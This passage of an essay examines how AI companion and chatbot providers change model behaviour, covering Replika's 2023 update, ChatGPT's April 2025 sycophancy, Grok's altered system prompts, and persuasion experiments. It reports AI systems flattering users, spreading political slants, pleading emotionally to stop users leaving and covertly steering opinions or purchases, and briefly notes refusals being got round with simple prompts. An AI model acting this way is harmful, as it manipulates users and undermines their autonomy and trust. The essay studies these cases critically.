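| Companion turns cold | 50.6 |
| Companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39.0 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| No change | 13.9 |
| Companion understands language better | 21.4 |
| Companion can love hundreds of users at once | 40.0 |

It is not surprising that people expect to mourn a companion that rejects them, especially when the researchers spell out the rejection. The results for the option to go back are more useful. It reduced mourning by less than 12 points, and participants who had it still rated the cold companion's loss of identity at 70 out of 100, compared with 23 when nothing had changed. The option slightly increased mourning when the companion stayed the same, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

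Better language skills also raised the score for lost identity, from 18 to 46, though they caused much less mourning than the other changes. Users seem to notice many kinds of change but to grieve mainly over those that affect the relationship. Participants were reacting to imagined updates, and most people in the first experiment used a free app and thought of their companion as a friend. People who consider their companion a spouse might react more strongly.

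None of the experiments measured whether users regretted what they had told the companion before it changed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a provider can cause grief by changing a companion, but only indirect evidence about privacy.

### Lange's case against one-sided power

Lange distinguishes three parties, the user, the companion and the provider. The user talks to the companion and forms expectations of it, but the provider decides how it behaves. Lange calls this "constitutive control", meaning that the provider can determine the companion's responses and dispositions, alter them without the companion's consent or resistance, and end its existence as that companion. An employer or a therapist may influence a human friend's behaviour, but no outsider has all three capacities over that friend.

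Lange then sets out three conditions that the norms of personal relationships normally presuppose. A relationship that fails them cannot support those norms, though meeting them does not guarantee a good relationship.

| Condition | What it requires | How a companion fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Each party's contributions come from within the interaction | The provider specifies the companion's tone, limits and style |
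| Non-control | No outsider can alter at will how either party responds | The provider can rewrite the companion overnight |
| Non-substitutability | No outsider can replace either party while the interaction formally continues | A new model can take over the old conversation history |

A provider has what Lange calls "unilateral relationship revision power" when it can rewrite the companion in this way without having to answer for it inside the conversation. The power becomes wrong when the provider also designs the product to encourage trust, reliance and commitment. It is not wrong by itself, since a novelist has it over a character.

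The moral argument starts from the claim that someone who deliberately leads others to rely on them takes on obligations, as a financial adviser does after months of winning a client's confidence. Lange then argues that even a firm that gives notice and pays compensation does something wrong if its service invites expectations of personal continuity that the firm cannot guarantee. Lange concludes that designing such a companion is wrong *pro tanto*, even if the provider intends no harm and never releases a bad update. This means that there is a serious moral reason against designing it, which other reasons can outweigh.

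Lange identifies three implications. In "normative hollowing", the companion expresses care, but nobody in the conversation takes on the commitment that care usually brings. In "displaced vulnerability", the user makes herself vulnerable to the companion, but the provider controls what happens to her and she cannot confront it in the conversation. In "structural irreconcilability", nobody in the conversation can acknowledge a harmful change or earn forgiveness for it, so on this view switching Lily Rose back was another product decision rather than a reconciliation.

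Lange proposes three principles for design and policy:

- **Commitment calibration:** A provider should not let a companion promise "I'll always be here for you" unless it will stand behind what that conveys.
- **Policy guardrails:** Independent reviewers should examine updates that affect established relationships, providers should give notice, and rules should restrict making money from intimate disclosures.
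- **Continuity assurance:** Providers should offer a period for opting out of personality changes, let users take their conversation history elsewhere, and help them when a service closes.

Luka would have failed all three in February 2023. It had sold romance that it was not prepared to keep offering, users knew of no independent review, and they could not opt out. Luka did offer a choice between versions seven weeks after the change, which was close to what Lange recommends but came late.

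### Objections and replies

Lange argues that a companion's design leads users to expect loyalty whatever they believe about the technology, and that a disclaimer in the terms of service does not cancel that expectation. This answers the objection that users know a companion is a product and so may have no right to expect loyalty from it. Lange's account fits one user quoted by giovanh, who knew that their companion, Lexi, "wasn't real", but had learned to trust again because she would always be there and would never reject them.

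However, a user can know that Lexi is software without knowing that Luka may change her. Lange's argument concerns warranted expectations, which depend partly on what the provider tells users. Luka's users had good grounds to expect continuity, since Kuyda had told them in January that nothing would disappear. They would have much weaker grounds if a company's companion regularly explained in conversation what its maker might change. Lange's reply therefore defeats a defence based on small print, but not one based on honest disclosure in the conversations where users come to trust the companion.

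Human relationships can have outside controllers too. Lange discusses parents who hire a nanny. They can set her duties and dismiss her, but they cannot rewrite her temperament, so if they dislike it they must hire someone else. This argument is less convincing for jobs that employers script closely. In one version of Lange's example, a financial adviser follows a playbook that includes techniques for building intimacy, so much of what the client takes for personal attention comes from the firm. Lange accepts that the firm wrongs its clients, so the wrong is not unique to AI.

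A human adviser whose firm tells her to exploit a client's illness can still refuse, warn the client or resign. A provider could train a companion to refuse such an order, but it could also later train it to comply. For someone deciding what to confide, this difference probably matters more than who wrote the script.

Changes that protect people are a harder case for Lange. Motherboard reports that in 2021 some users complained of unwanted sexual advances from their Replikas, including users who had told the app they were underage. Luka needed to stop this. Lange can agree, because a *pro tanto* wrong may be justified overall, and would add that the provider still owes users notice and support. But a compulsory notice period could leave a dangerous companion running for weeks, and Lange does not say how to handle emergencies. A workable rule would let the provider act at once and require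 it to justify the change to reviewers soon afterwards.

Such reviewers would have had difficult questions for Luka, because Kuyda wrote in February that a safe companion was impossible with unfiltered models, yet in March Luka restored the old version for longstanding users. Better age checks and a block on unsolicited advances would have dealt with the worst complaints without taking the feature away from adults who wanted it. Safety was a good reason to change Replika, but it does not explain why Luka removed the feature for everyone or said so little about it.

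A companion that nobody could change might also be worse, because it would keep its faults, including any habit of encouraging dangerous behaviour, and would fall behind as models improved. Lange does not ask for this, and exempts companions that run locally under the user's own control, because then no outsider holds the power. Some Replika users in the study by Henriksen and colleagues favoured local AI for this reason. But local control also makes the user responsible for repairs and safety, and a person in crisis may be badly placed to decide which safeguards her companion should have.

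Lange's claim about reconciliation also seems too strong. Kuyda took part in the Reddit forum, and giovanh quotes a user who told her there that they would never forgive her personally, so the user had found someone to hold responsible. Lange would classify this as a customer addressing a vendor, but Luka reversed the change for existing users after the protests, and Butterworth at least was happy with the result. Accountability outside the conversation may be enough if it works, but here it took a public outcry. A user whose companion changed in a small way that nobody else noticed would have had much less influence.

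### What a user could take back

*Alignment Is Not Enough* describes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, in which some users said they had told their Replika secrets they had told no human. Even if they stopped confiding after the update, they could not withdraw what they had already disclosed. Lange treats this as a case of displaced vulnerability, because a new policy governed old disclosures and users could not challenge it in the conversation.

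The update was not clearly a breach of confidence. The changed companions mostly refused to discuss certain subjects, and there is no evidence that they used old secrets to sell things or pressure anyone. By the standard applied to the Friend pendant, the main wrong was closer to abandonment. But some users had confided in the companion believing it would not judge them, and it now rejected subjects it had once accepted. It also still held their secrets, which it could use in worse ways after a later update.

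Replika could mislead users about who would learn their secrets. One user whose posts Henriksen and colleagues analysed recalled that it sometimes said it would not disclose anything to Luka. It could not keep that promise, because Luka collects every message users send and receive.

Deletion would be the most direct way for users to take back what they had confided. Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues examined Replika's privacy policy after the update in *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats* and found no stated limit on how long Luka keeps data. The policy gave users a right to erasure but described it as covering data collected on the basis of consent, so it was unclear what Luka might keep. Luka also uses conversations to train its models, and deleting the stored text would not by itself remove what a model had learned from it. Complete deletion would also erase the companion's memories, as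 smashing a Friend pendant does.

Export gives the user a copy of her data but does not delete the provider's copy. It would help someone move to a companion that runs on her own computer, but if she moved to another company, a second provider would receive the same secrets. The right to a copy may also be hard to use. One of the researchers asked Luka for his data on 28 March and had received nothing by 10 August.

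Returning to the old version comes closest to restoring the terms on which the user confided in the companion, because the companion again responds as it did then. It is also practical, at least for a time. Replika's *Introducing Advanced AI mode* describes a switch in the chat window that lets users move between models. But the provider can still change or retire the old version, as Butterworth recognised, and the experiments suggest that many users would not feel fully reassured. A return also would not undo anything the changed companion had already done with old disclosures.

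These remedies would be more useful if providers offered them before an update. A provider could describe the new behaviour and withhold the companion's memories from the new version until the user accepted it. Meanwhile, she could delete the memories, export them or stay with the old version, which is known as version pinning. On its help page, Replika instead advises users whose companion feels different after an update to keep chatting and reacting until it seems like itself again. A user who follows this advice gives the changed companion more information before she knows whether she can trust it.

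All of these choices belong to the user, but she has probably told her companion about other people too. If she confided her sister's secret, her sister would not learn of the update and could not ask for the old companion back.

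## ChatGPT and Grok: what users were told when behaviour changed

Replika users could tell at once that their companions had changed, although Luka explained little. In 2025 OpenAI and xAI also changed how their general chatbots, ChatGPT and Grok, behaved, and afterwards published accounts of what had gone wrong. Neither chatbot listens all day, but many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice. A provider could also change an always-on companion by the same two methods, training the model further or editing its system prompt.

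### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company announced in its *Model Release Notes* "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would guide conversations "toward productive outcomes". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin (2025) reported.

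The model agreed with people far too readily, a tendency usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One user complained on the company's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

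The flattery came from the model's training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several "reward signals", such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also found cases where memory made the flattery worse, but no evidence of a broad effect.

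The results of OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, but none of those tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mainly checked for harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares how small groups of users react to different versions, people seemed to like the new model. People tend to like flattery, so this test was badly suited to catching it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI relied on the automated and A/B test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

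By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear, and OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller account of 2 May, which reminded him of a good engineering report on a service outage.

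In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, to list their known limitations, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. This was a clear advance on August 2024, when it wrote in the release notes that it would like to tell users exactly how the model's responses differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. That problem also limits what any notice can tell users. OpenAI could not have warned them about the flattery on 25 April because it had not yet recognised it.

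### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI has announced many changes since. Between 22 January and 18 March 2026 it added 11 entries to its release notes, four of them about ChatGPT's tone. In January it promised a more conversational default personality, and in February a "more measured and grounded" tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quotes Altman on the February update: "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better." None of the four entries lists a known limitation. The 16 March entry is probably the most useful, because it quotes phrases that users should now see less often, such as "You'll never believe…".

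On 10 January, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on an answer at two settings, and accidentally did the same at a third. It first mentioned these changes in its release notes more than three weeks later, on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users after protests. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Altman then pledged "plenty of notice" before any retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, both of which it retired later that year. By that standard, GPT-4o's users did not get plenty of notice, especially as OpenAI knew that some of them were attached to the model's warmth.

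OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models offered a better personality and adjustable styles such as "Friendly". The percentage has the same weakness as Amazon's figure for its Echo setting. If it covers all ChatGPT users, most of them did not pay and so could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025 would be half a million people. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* describes a #keep4o protest that raised worries about accessibility.

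Business, enterprise and education customers had longer than individuals to use GPT-4o, keeping it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI offered this temporary form of version pinning to customers with workflows to protect, but not to individuals who had confided in the model.

When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. This is a clear example of the substitution Lange describes, and it also matters for privacy, because someone who reopened a long conversation about her marriage and sent one more message would have given all of it to a different model. OpenAI disclosed the switch in its release notes, but it could have asked users in the conversation before letting the new model read their old messages.

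### Grok's changed instructions

Grok answers public posts on the social network X when users tag it. Elon Musk owns both X and Grok's developer, xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee who he said had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. Fortune (2025) quotes him as being glad that the company kept its prompts open, because this let users catch the problem.

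A second change, on 14 May, made Grok bring up the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. In a statement reprinted by IT-Online, xAI said an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter review and a team to monitor Grok at all hours.

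The July episode began with a deliberate update, which Musk announced on Friday 4 July. He said xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference, CBS News reported. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes two instructions that xAI added to the public prompt that weekend, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok's replies praised Hitler and used the name "MechaHitler".

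The new public instructions looked like the obvious cause, and Willison at first guessed that they were. A few days later, xAI blamed other lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) explains that, by xAI's account, a code update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back outdated instructions, which remained in use for 16 hours. xAI had tested the prompt piece by piece and identified three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces:

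- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should match the tone, context and language of the post it answered.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce any hatred already in a thread. If so, instructions mostly about style changed what Grok would say on a political subject. Willison also relays the programmer Ian Bicking's sceptical point that a small prompt change doesn't make other companies' models produce Nazi content, so xAI's approach to safety must already have been looser.

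xAI had thus blamed a misguided employee in February, an unnamed person in May and a code update in July. The explanations may all be true. They would still leave out the changes that the company made on purpose.

### What published prompts reveal

New York Times reporters could examine those deliberate changes because xAI had published its prompts. They put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, the interface for software developers, and repeated them with prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the instructions caused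 much of the slant. Some changes had followed Musk's complaints about Grok.

The method works only if the published prompts are complete. The first of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July did not appear in the published history, so the Times could not have reproduced the behaviour of 8 July from the public copy with any confidence. Willison called the company's manual publishing process "clearly not adequate" and suggested that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI put a new prompt into use.

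Some behaviour does not come from a written instruction. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched X for Musk's views first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the model inferred it should align itself with the company or Musk. xAI then added an instruction to answer from independent analysis. Users could see this fix in the published prompt, but earlier versions of the prompt had not revealed the problem.

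For someone who confides in a companion character, that character's prompt matters most, but xAI did not publish all of these prompts voluntarily. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the prompts for Ani, a romantic character, and for a therapist character. Another character's prompt directed it to convince users of conspiracy theories.

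In November 2025, Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" by users after Grok's replies claimed he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. In March 2026, X investigated further racist posts by Grok, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Neither report identifies a changed instruction. xAI's encyclopedia, Grokipedia, is a clearer case of a change made without notice. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that Grokipedia stopped reviewing edits months before the two researchers made this public.

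A test from October 2026 suggests that much can remain hidden in a model even when its prompts are public. The research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of almost 500 American elections. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. These percentages exaggerate the strength of the leanings, because a slight but consistent preference can produce a near-unanimous result when a model has to choose. The consumer apps refused to choose, though the lead researcher got round the refusals with simple prompts.

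### An unintended drift and a political instruction

ChatGPT's flattery affected conversations on every subject, though nobody at OpenAI had ordered it. Grok's behaviour changed in May because someone at xAI wrote an instruction about one political claim. Neither change required a new device, new facts about the user or any action by the user.

People noticed Grok's political instruction in May because it worked so badly, though its purpose would have been clear to anyone who read it. If Grok had mentioned South Africa only when asked about it, many users would have taken the reply as its ordinary opinion. ChatGPT's flattery was also obvious, at least to those who found it absurd. People in distress, who most needed an honest answer, may have been the least likely to question praise.

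The two changes also differ morally for someone who has confided in a companion. If a companion uses a remembered quarrel to encourage a rash resignation, it serves the user badly, but its maker may not have intended that. Using the same person's fear of crime to promote its provider's politics would exploit a confidence for someone else's benefit, which is a breach by the standard applied to the Friend pendant. Grok's May replies were public and there is no evidence that they drew on anyone's secrets, but a provider could give the same instruction to a companion that holds many secrets. Experiments would be needed to measure how far this could change a user's opinions.

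### The contents of a useful notice

These cases suggest six things that users need to know about a change. The first is what will be different, described specifically enough that the description could be proved wrong. "Productive outcomes" could describe almost any update. Users also need to know why the change was made, including whether the provider earns money from it, and who ordered it. Naming a job or department would be enough to show whether the order came from safety staff, advertisers or the owner.

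Examples of answers from before and after the change would let users judge it for themselves, much as the Times did with Grok. At least one example should concern a personal problem, because general-knowledge questions would not have revealed ChatGPT's flattery. In the notice, the provider should also explain whether the new version can use what people told the old one, and how to opt out of that use.

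A notice to Daniel might explain that from 1 March his companion will suggest a paid wellness service when someone seems under strain, and that the company's sales department requested this change and earns a fee. It could add that when he asks how to support a friend in therapy, the companion used to suggest calling her and will now also suggest the service. It could also say that the companion will use existing memories, including those about other people, unless Daniel withholds them or keeps the old version. Such a notice would be useful partly because few companies would want to send it.

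| | ChatGPT update, 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o retirement, 29 January 2026 | Grok update, 4–7 July 2025 | xAI's explanation, 12 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | "Subtle" changes to responses | Named models and a date | "Improved"; some instructions published | Three instructions quoted |
| Why | To feel more intuitive and effective | Low use; better successors | Not explained | Code update restored old instructions |
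| Who ordered it | Company only | Company only | Company only | Nobody named |
| Examples before and after | None | None | None | None |
| Stored memories | New rules for saving; nothing about old ones | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| How to decline | No way | No way; style settings offered | No way | Not covered |

xAI gave the exact wording of instructions, which OpenAI does not. OpenAI's later account of the April update was much better on causes and on its own mistakes. Both companies were most informative after something had gone wrong, when users could no longer decide what to tell the earlier version.

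Standing policies fill some of the gaps. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025) credited xAI and Anthropic with publishing system prompts, and found no such transparency from OpenAI, Google or Meta for their most advanced systems. OpenAI does publish a Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave, with a log of revisions. In October 2025 it added a section that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance, even if a user sees the assistant as a companion. The Model Spec gives users and critics a standard to hold the company to. But it already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when the model drifted away from it without any change to the text. A published specification therefore cannot replace notice of how a model actually behaves.

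### The objection that nobody reads notices

Most people would not read eleven entries in eight weeks, and an always-on companion might come with updates from several suppliers. Nissenbaum's criticism of privacy notices also applies here. Register and colleagues' review of privacy fatigue suggests that constant notices could make people less careful. On this view, the six-part notice would mainly protect the company that sent it.

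The objection is strong against sending everyone every notice, but weaker against sending a few specific ones. In Cuadra and colleagues' study, cards about specific information flows prompted concerns among the older adults who took part. A provider could log all changes publicly and interrupt the conversation only when an update affects what the companion recommends, how it handles contested subjects or how it uses things users confided earlier. A fix for teaser phrases could be recorded in the log without interrupting anyone.

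The provider would then decide which changes are important. OpenAI, for example, thought April's update was subtle. Independent auditors could check that judgement if they received every change, along with the instructions actually in use and the test results. They could ask each version the same set of personal and political questions and use statistical tests to look for unreported changes. With this access, they would have caught the lines missing from Grok's public prompts more easily than volunteers could.

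OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but the company overruled them, so reporting alone would not have stopped it. Auditors would need the power to delay an update, with an exception for urgent safety fixes. The provider would still have to ask each user whether she wants a changed companion to keep her confidences, because auditors could not decide that for her.

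## Persuasion experiments: how far a companion could move its user

A provider that changes a companion's values may also change what its users believe, buy or do. Researchers have measured this kind of influence with chatbots, mostly in typed conversations lasting a few minutes. Their results range from almost no effect to nearly tripling the share of people who choose a sponsored product.

### Persuasion and manipulation

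Persuasion, strictly defined, means influencing people openly by giving them reasons to weigh, while manipulation is hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to "covertly influence another person's decision-making" by exploiting that person's vulnerabilities. In a longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), they distinguish it from coercion, which openly leaves people no acceptable alternative. They consider the damage to autonomy more serious than any financial loss, so by their standard a companion could manipulate Daniel into buying something even if he likes what he buys.

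An undisclosed value change does not always meet this definition. OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, and secretly improving a companion's spelling would not influence anyone's decisions. The paid wellness service is a much clearer case. Daniel would see the recommendation but not the fee behind it, and the companion would make it when someone was under strain and less likely to compare alternatives.

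Most of the experimenters use "persuasion" more loosely, for any shift towards the model's side, whether or not the model gave good reasons. They also study personalisation, or adapting a model's messages to information known or inferred about a particular user. If personalisation greatly increases persuasion, a companion's memories give its provider power over the user as well as information about them.

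### Whether personal data makes a model more persuasive

The largest test found that personalisation had only a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The simplest form of personalisation gave the model each person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. Two more elaborate forms used training and added nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party.

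Personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. In a later manuscript of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report a shift of 8.5 points without personal data, so personalisation made the models about 5% more persuasive.

Other changes had much larger effects than personalisation. Models moved opinions by 10.6 points when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's further training had persuasive effects 3.5 points apart, about eight times the effect of personalisation. The more persuasive version also made more inaccurate claims. A provider could therefore make a companion more persuasive, and less truthful, through an update that used no new information about anyone.

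In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find that GPT-4 was much more persuasive when it had personal data about the person it was debating. They assigned 900 people to short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person who lacked them. When GPT-4 had no personal data, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

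Neither figure directly compares GPT-4 with and without personal data. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but an *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew the claim because of a calculation error. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with an interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase.

After the correction, the two studies hardly conflict. The 81% figure compares a model with people, whereas the 0.43-point figure compares models with and without personal data. Salvi and colleagues also had only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, too few to distinguish a small benefit from a large one. In those debates, GPT-4 wrote one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing an argument to suit the listener may have mattered more than it does when a model can present many facts.

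Smaller studies have found mixed results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse. A companion with faulty memories, like the assistant that stored a client's details as the user's own, might therefore be less persuasive than one with no memories.

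All of these studies used much less personal information than a companion learns. Age and party affiliation, for example, reveal little about what frightens someone. Many of the studies also concerned political topics, on which people often already have opinions. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that in everyday tasks, such as looking something up, users may know too little to judge whether to trust a chatbot.

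### Steering a choice the user asked for help with

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied one of those everyday tasks, shopping. In the experiment, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the average share of correct answers when participants named the books they thought the system had promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

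| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A different instruction was enough to make the chatbot persuasive, even without a long acquaintance with the reader. Hiding its intent made it less effective, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as they did with the search engine. This is close to what Daniel's provider would do if it secretly told his companion to favour a product.

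The warning and labels made little difference: the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so by their definition honestly labeled influence is not manipulative. Disclosure can therefore end the manipulation without giving the user much protection.

The stakes were low, however, and most participants had little reason to resist a recommendation, since only about a third kept their book when offered a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. Someone choosing a cancer clinic would probably be more careful, though fear might also make her easier to persuade.

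### Attachment and appeals at exit

A companion might also gain influence because its user becomes attached to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) by varying how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that, when added to the model's internal activity, makes it joke, claim feelings and show more interest in the user. Adding or subtracting different amounts of the vector produced five versions of the model, from cold to very warm. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

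On 100-point scales, people who used the warmer versions of the model reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones. They also relied on the model more (2.7 points) and felt more comfortable disclosing personal information (2.5 points). Moderate warmth produced the most attachment. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging at first, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. The warmer versions had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health.

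A provider could therefore strengthen attachment by adjusting one number, without learning anything new about the user. But the average effects on reliance and disclosure were small, and Kirk and colleagues did not test whether attached users were easier to persuade. Their measure of reliance included acting on the model's advice, but the model was not steering anyone towards a hidden goal.

Memory seems to affect attachment less than repeated contact does. Kirk and colleagues found that giving the model access to earlier chats mostly had no effect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Their closeness to the model grew at about the same rate whether it had access to earlier sessions, a profile drawn from a survey or no information about them.

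After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the advice. The model with memory had nothing to remember at that point, so the instruction to personalise, rather than any knowledge of the users, probably put people off. In an exploratory analysis, personal disclosures grew faster in the memory group, although its members did not report disclosing more than others. Memory may therefore help a provider mainly by getting users to reveal more about themselves, at least over a few days.

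After the five days, participants overall also found it more acceptable to tell AI systems intimate things. The study had no group that avoided chatbots for the week, so it cannot prove that the conversations caused this change. The result still gives some support to the sceptic's worry that a provider could create its own privacy norms by getting people used to its product.

Companion apps already appeal to attachment when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six apps after short chats in which GPT-4o played the user. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional appeal, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or implying that the companion would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish,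 a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, made no such appeals.

The researchers then had 1,161 Americans chat with a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When Jessie replied with a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When Jessie hinted that it had one more thing to say, they sent 3.60, and when it pleaded that it existed only for them, they sent 0.93. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. In about three quarters of 250 conversations where people kept writing, they said again that they wanted to leave.

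Even a few more messages give the user more chances to disclose something. The tactic can also hurt the company, because people who encountered it in a later experiment were more inclined to stop using the app.

These appeals challenge the view that manipulation must be hidden, since Jessie begs openly. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation can be overt. A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that users see the plea but not its commercial purpose. This reply works for users who take the plea at face value, but not for someone who knows its purpose and stays anyway, out of politeness.

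### From one experiment to ten million users

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing an undisclosed value change. The researchers recruited voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom chatbot for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For one group, they secretly changed the system prompt so that, over the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. The others kept the original chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

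The secret change moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

If a provider made the same secret change for ten million users, a shift of 1 percentage point would move 100,000 votes. The confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the result could be anything from 160,000 votes in the wrong direction to 370,000 in the intended one. Using the result from the open conversation instead would give 2.1 million votes, so the estimate depends heavily on the experiment chosen. Even 100,000 is probably too high for a provider that pushes everyone the same way, because some users would already agree.

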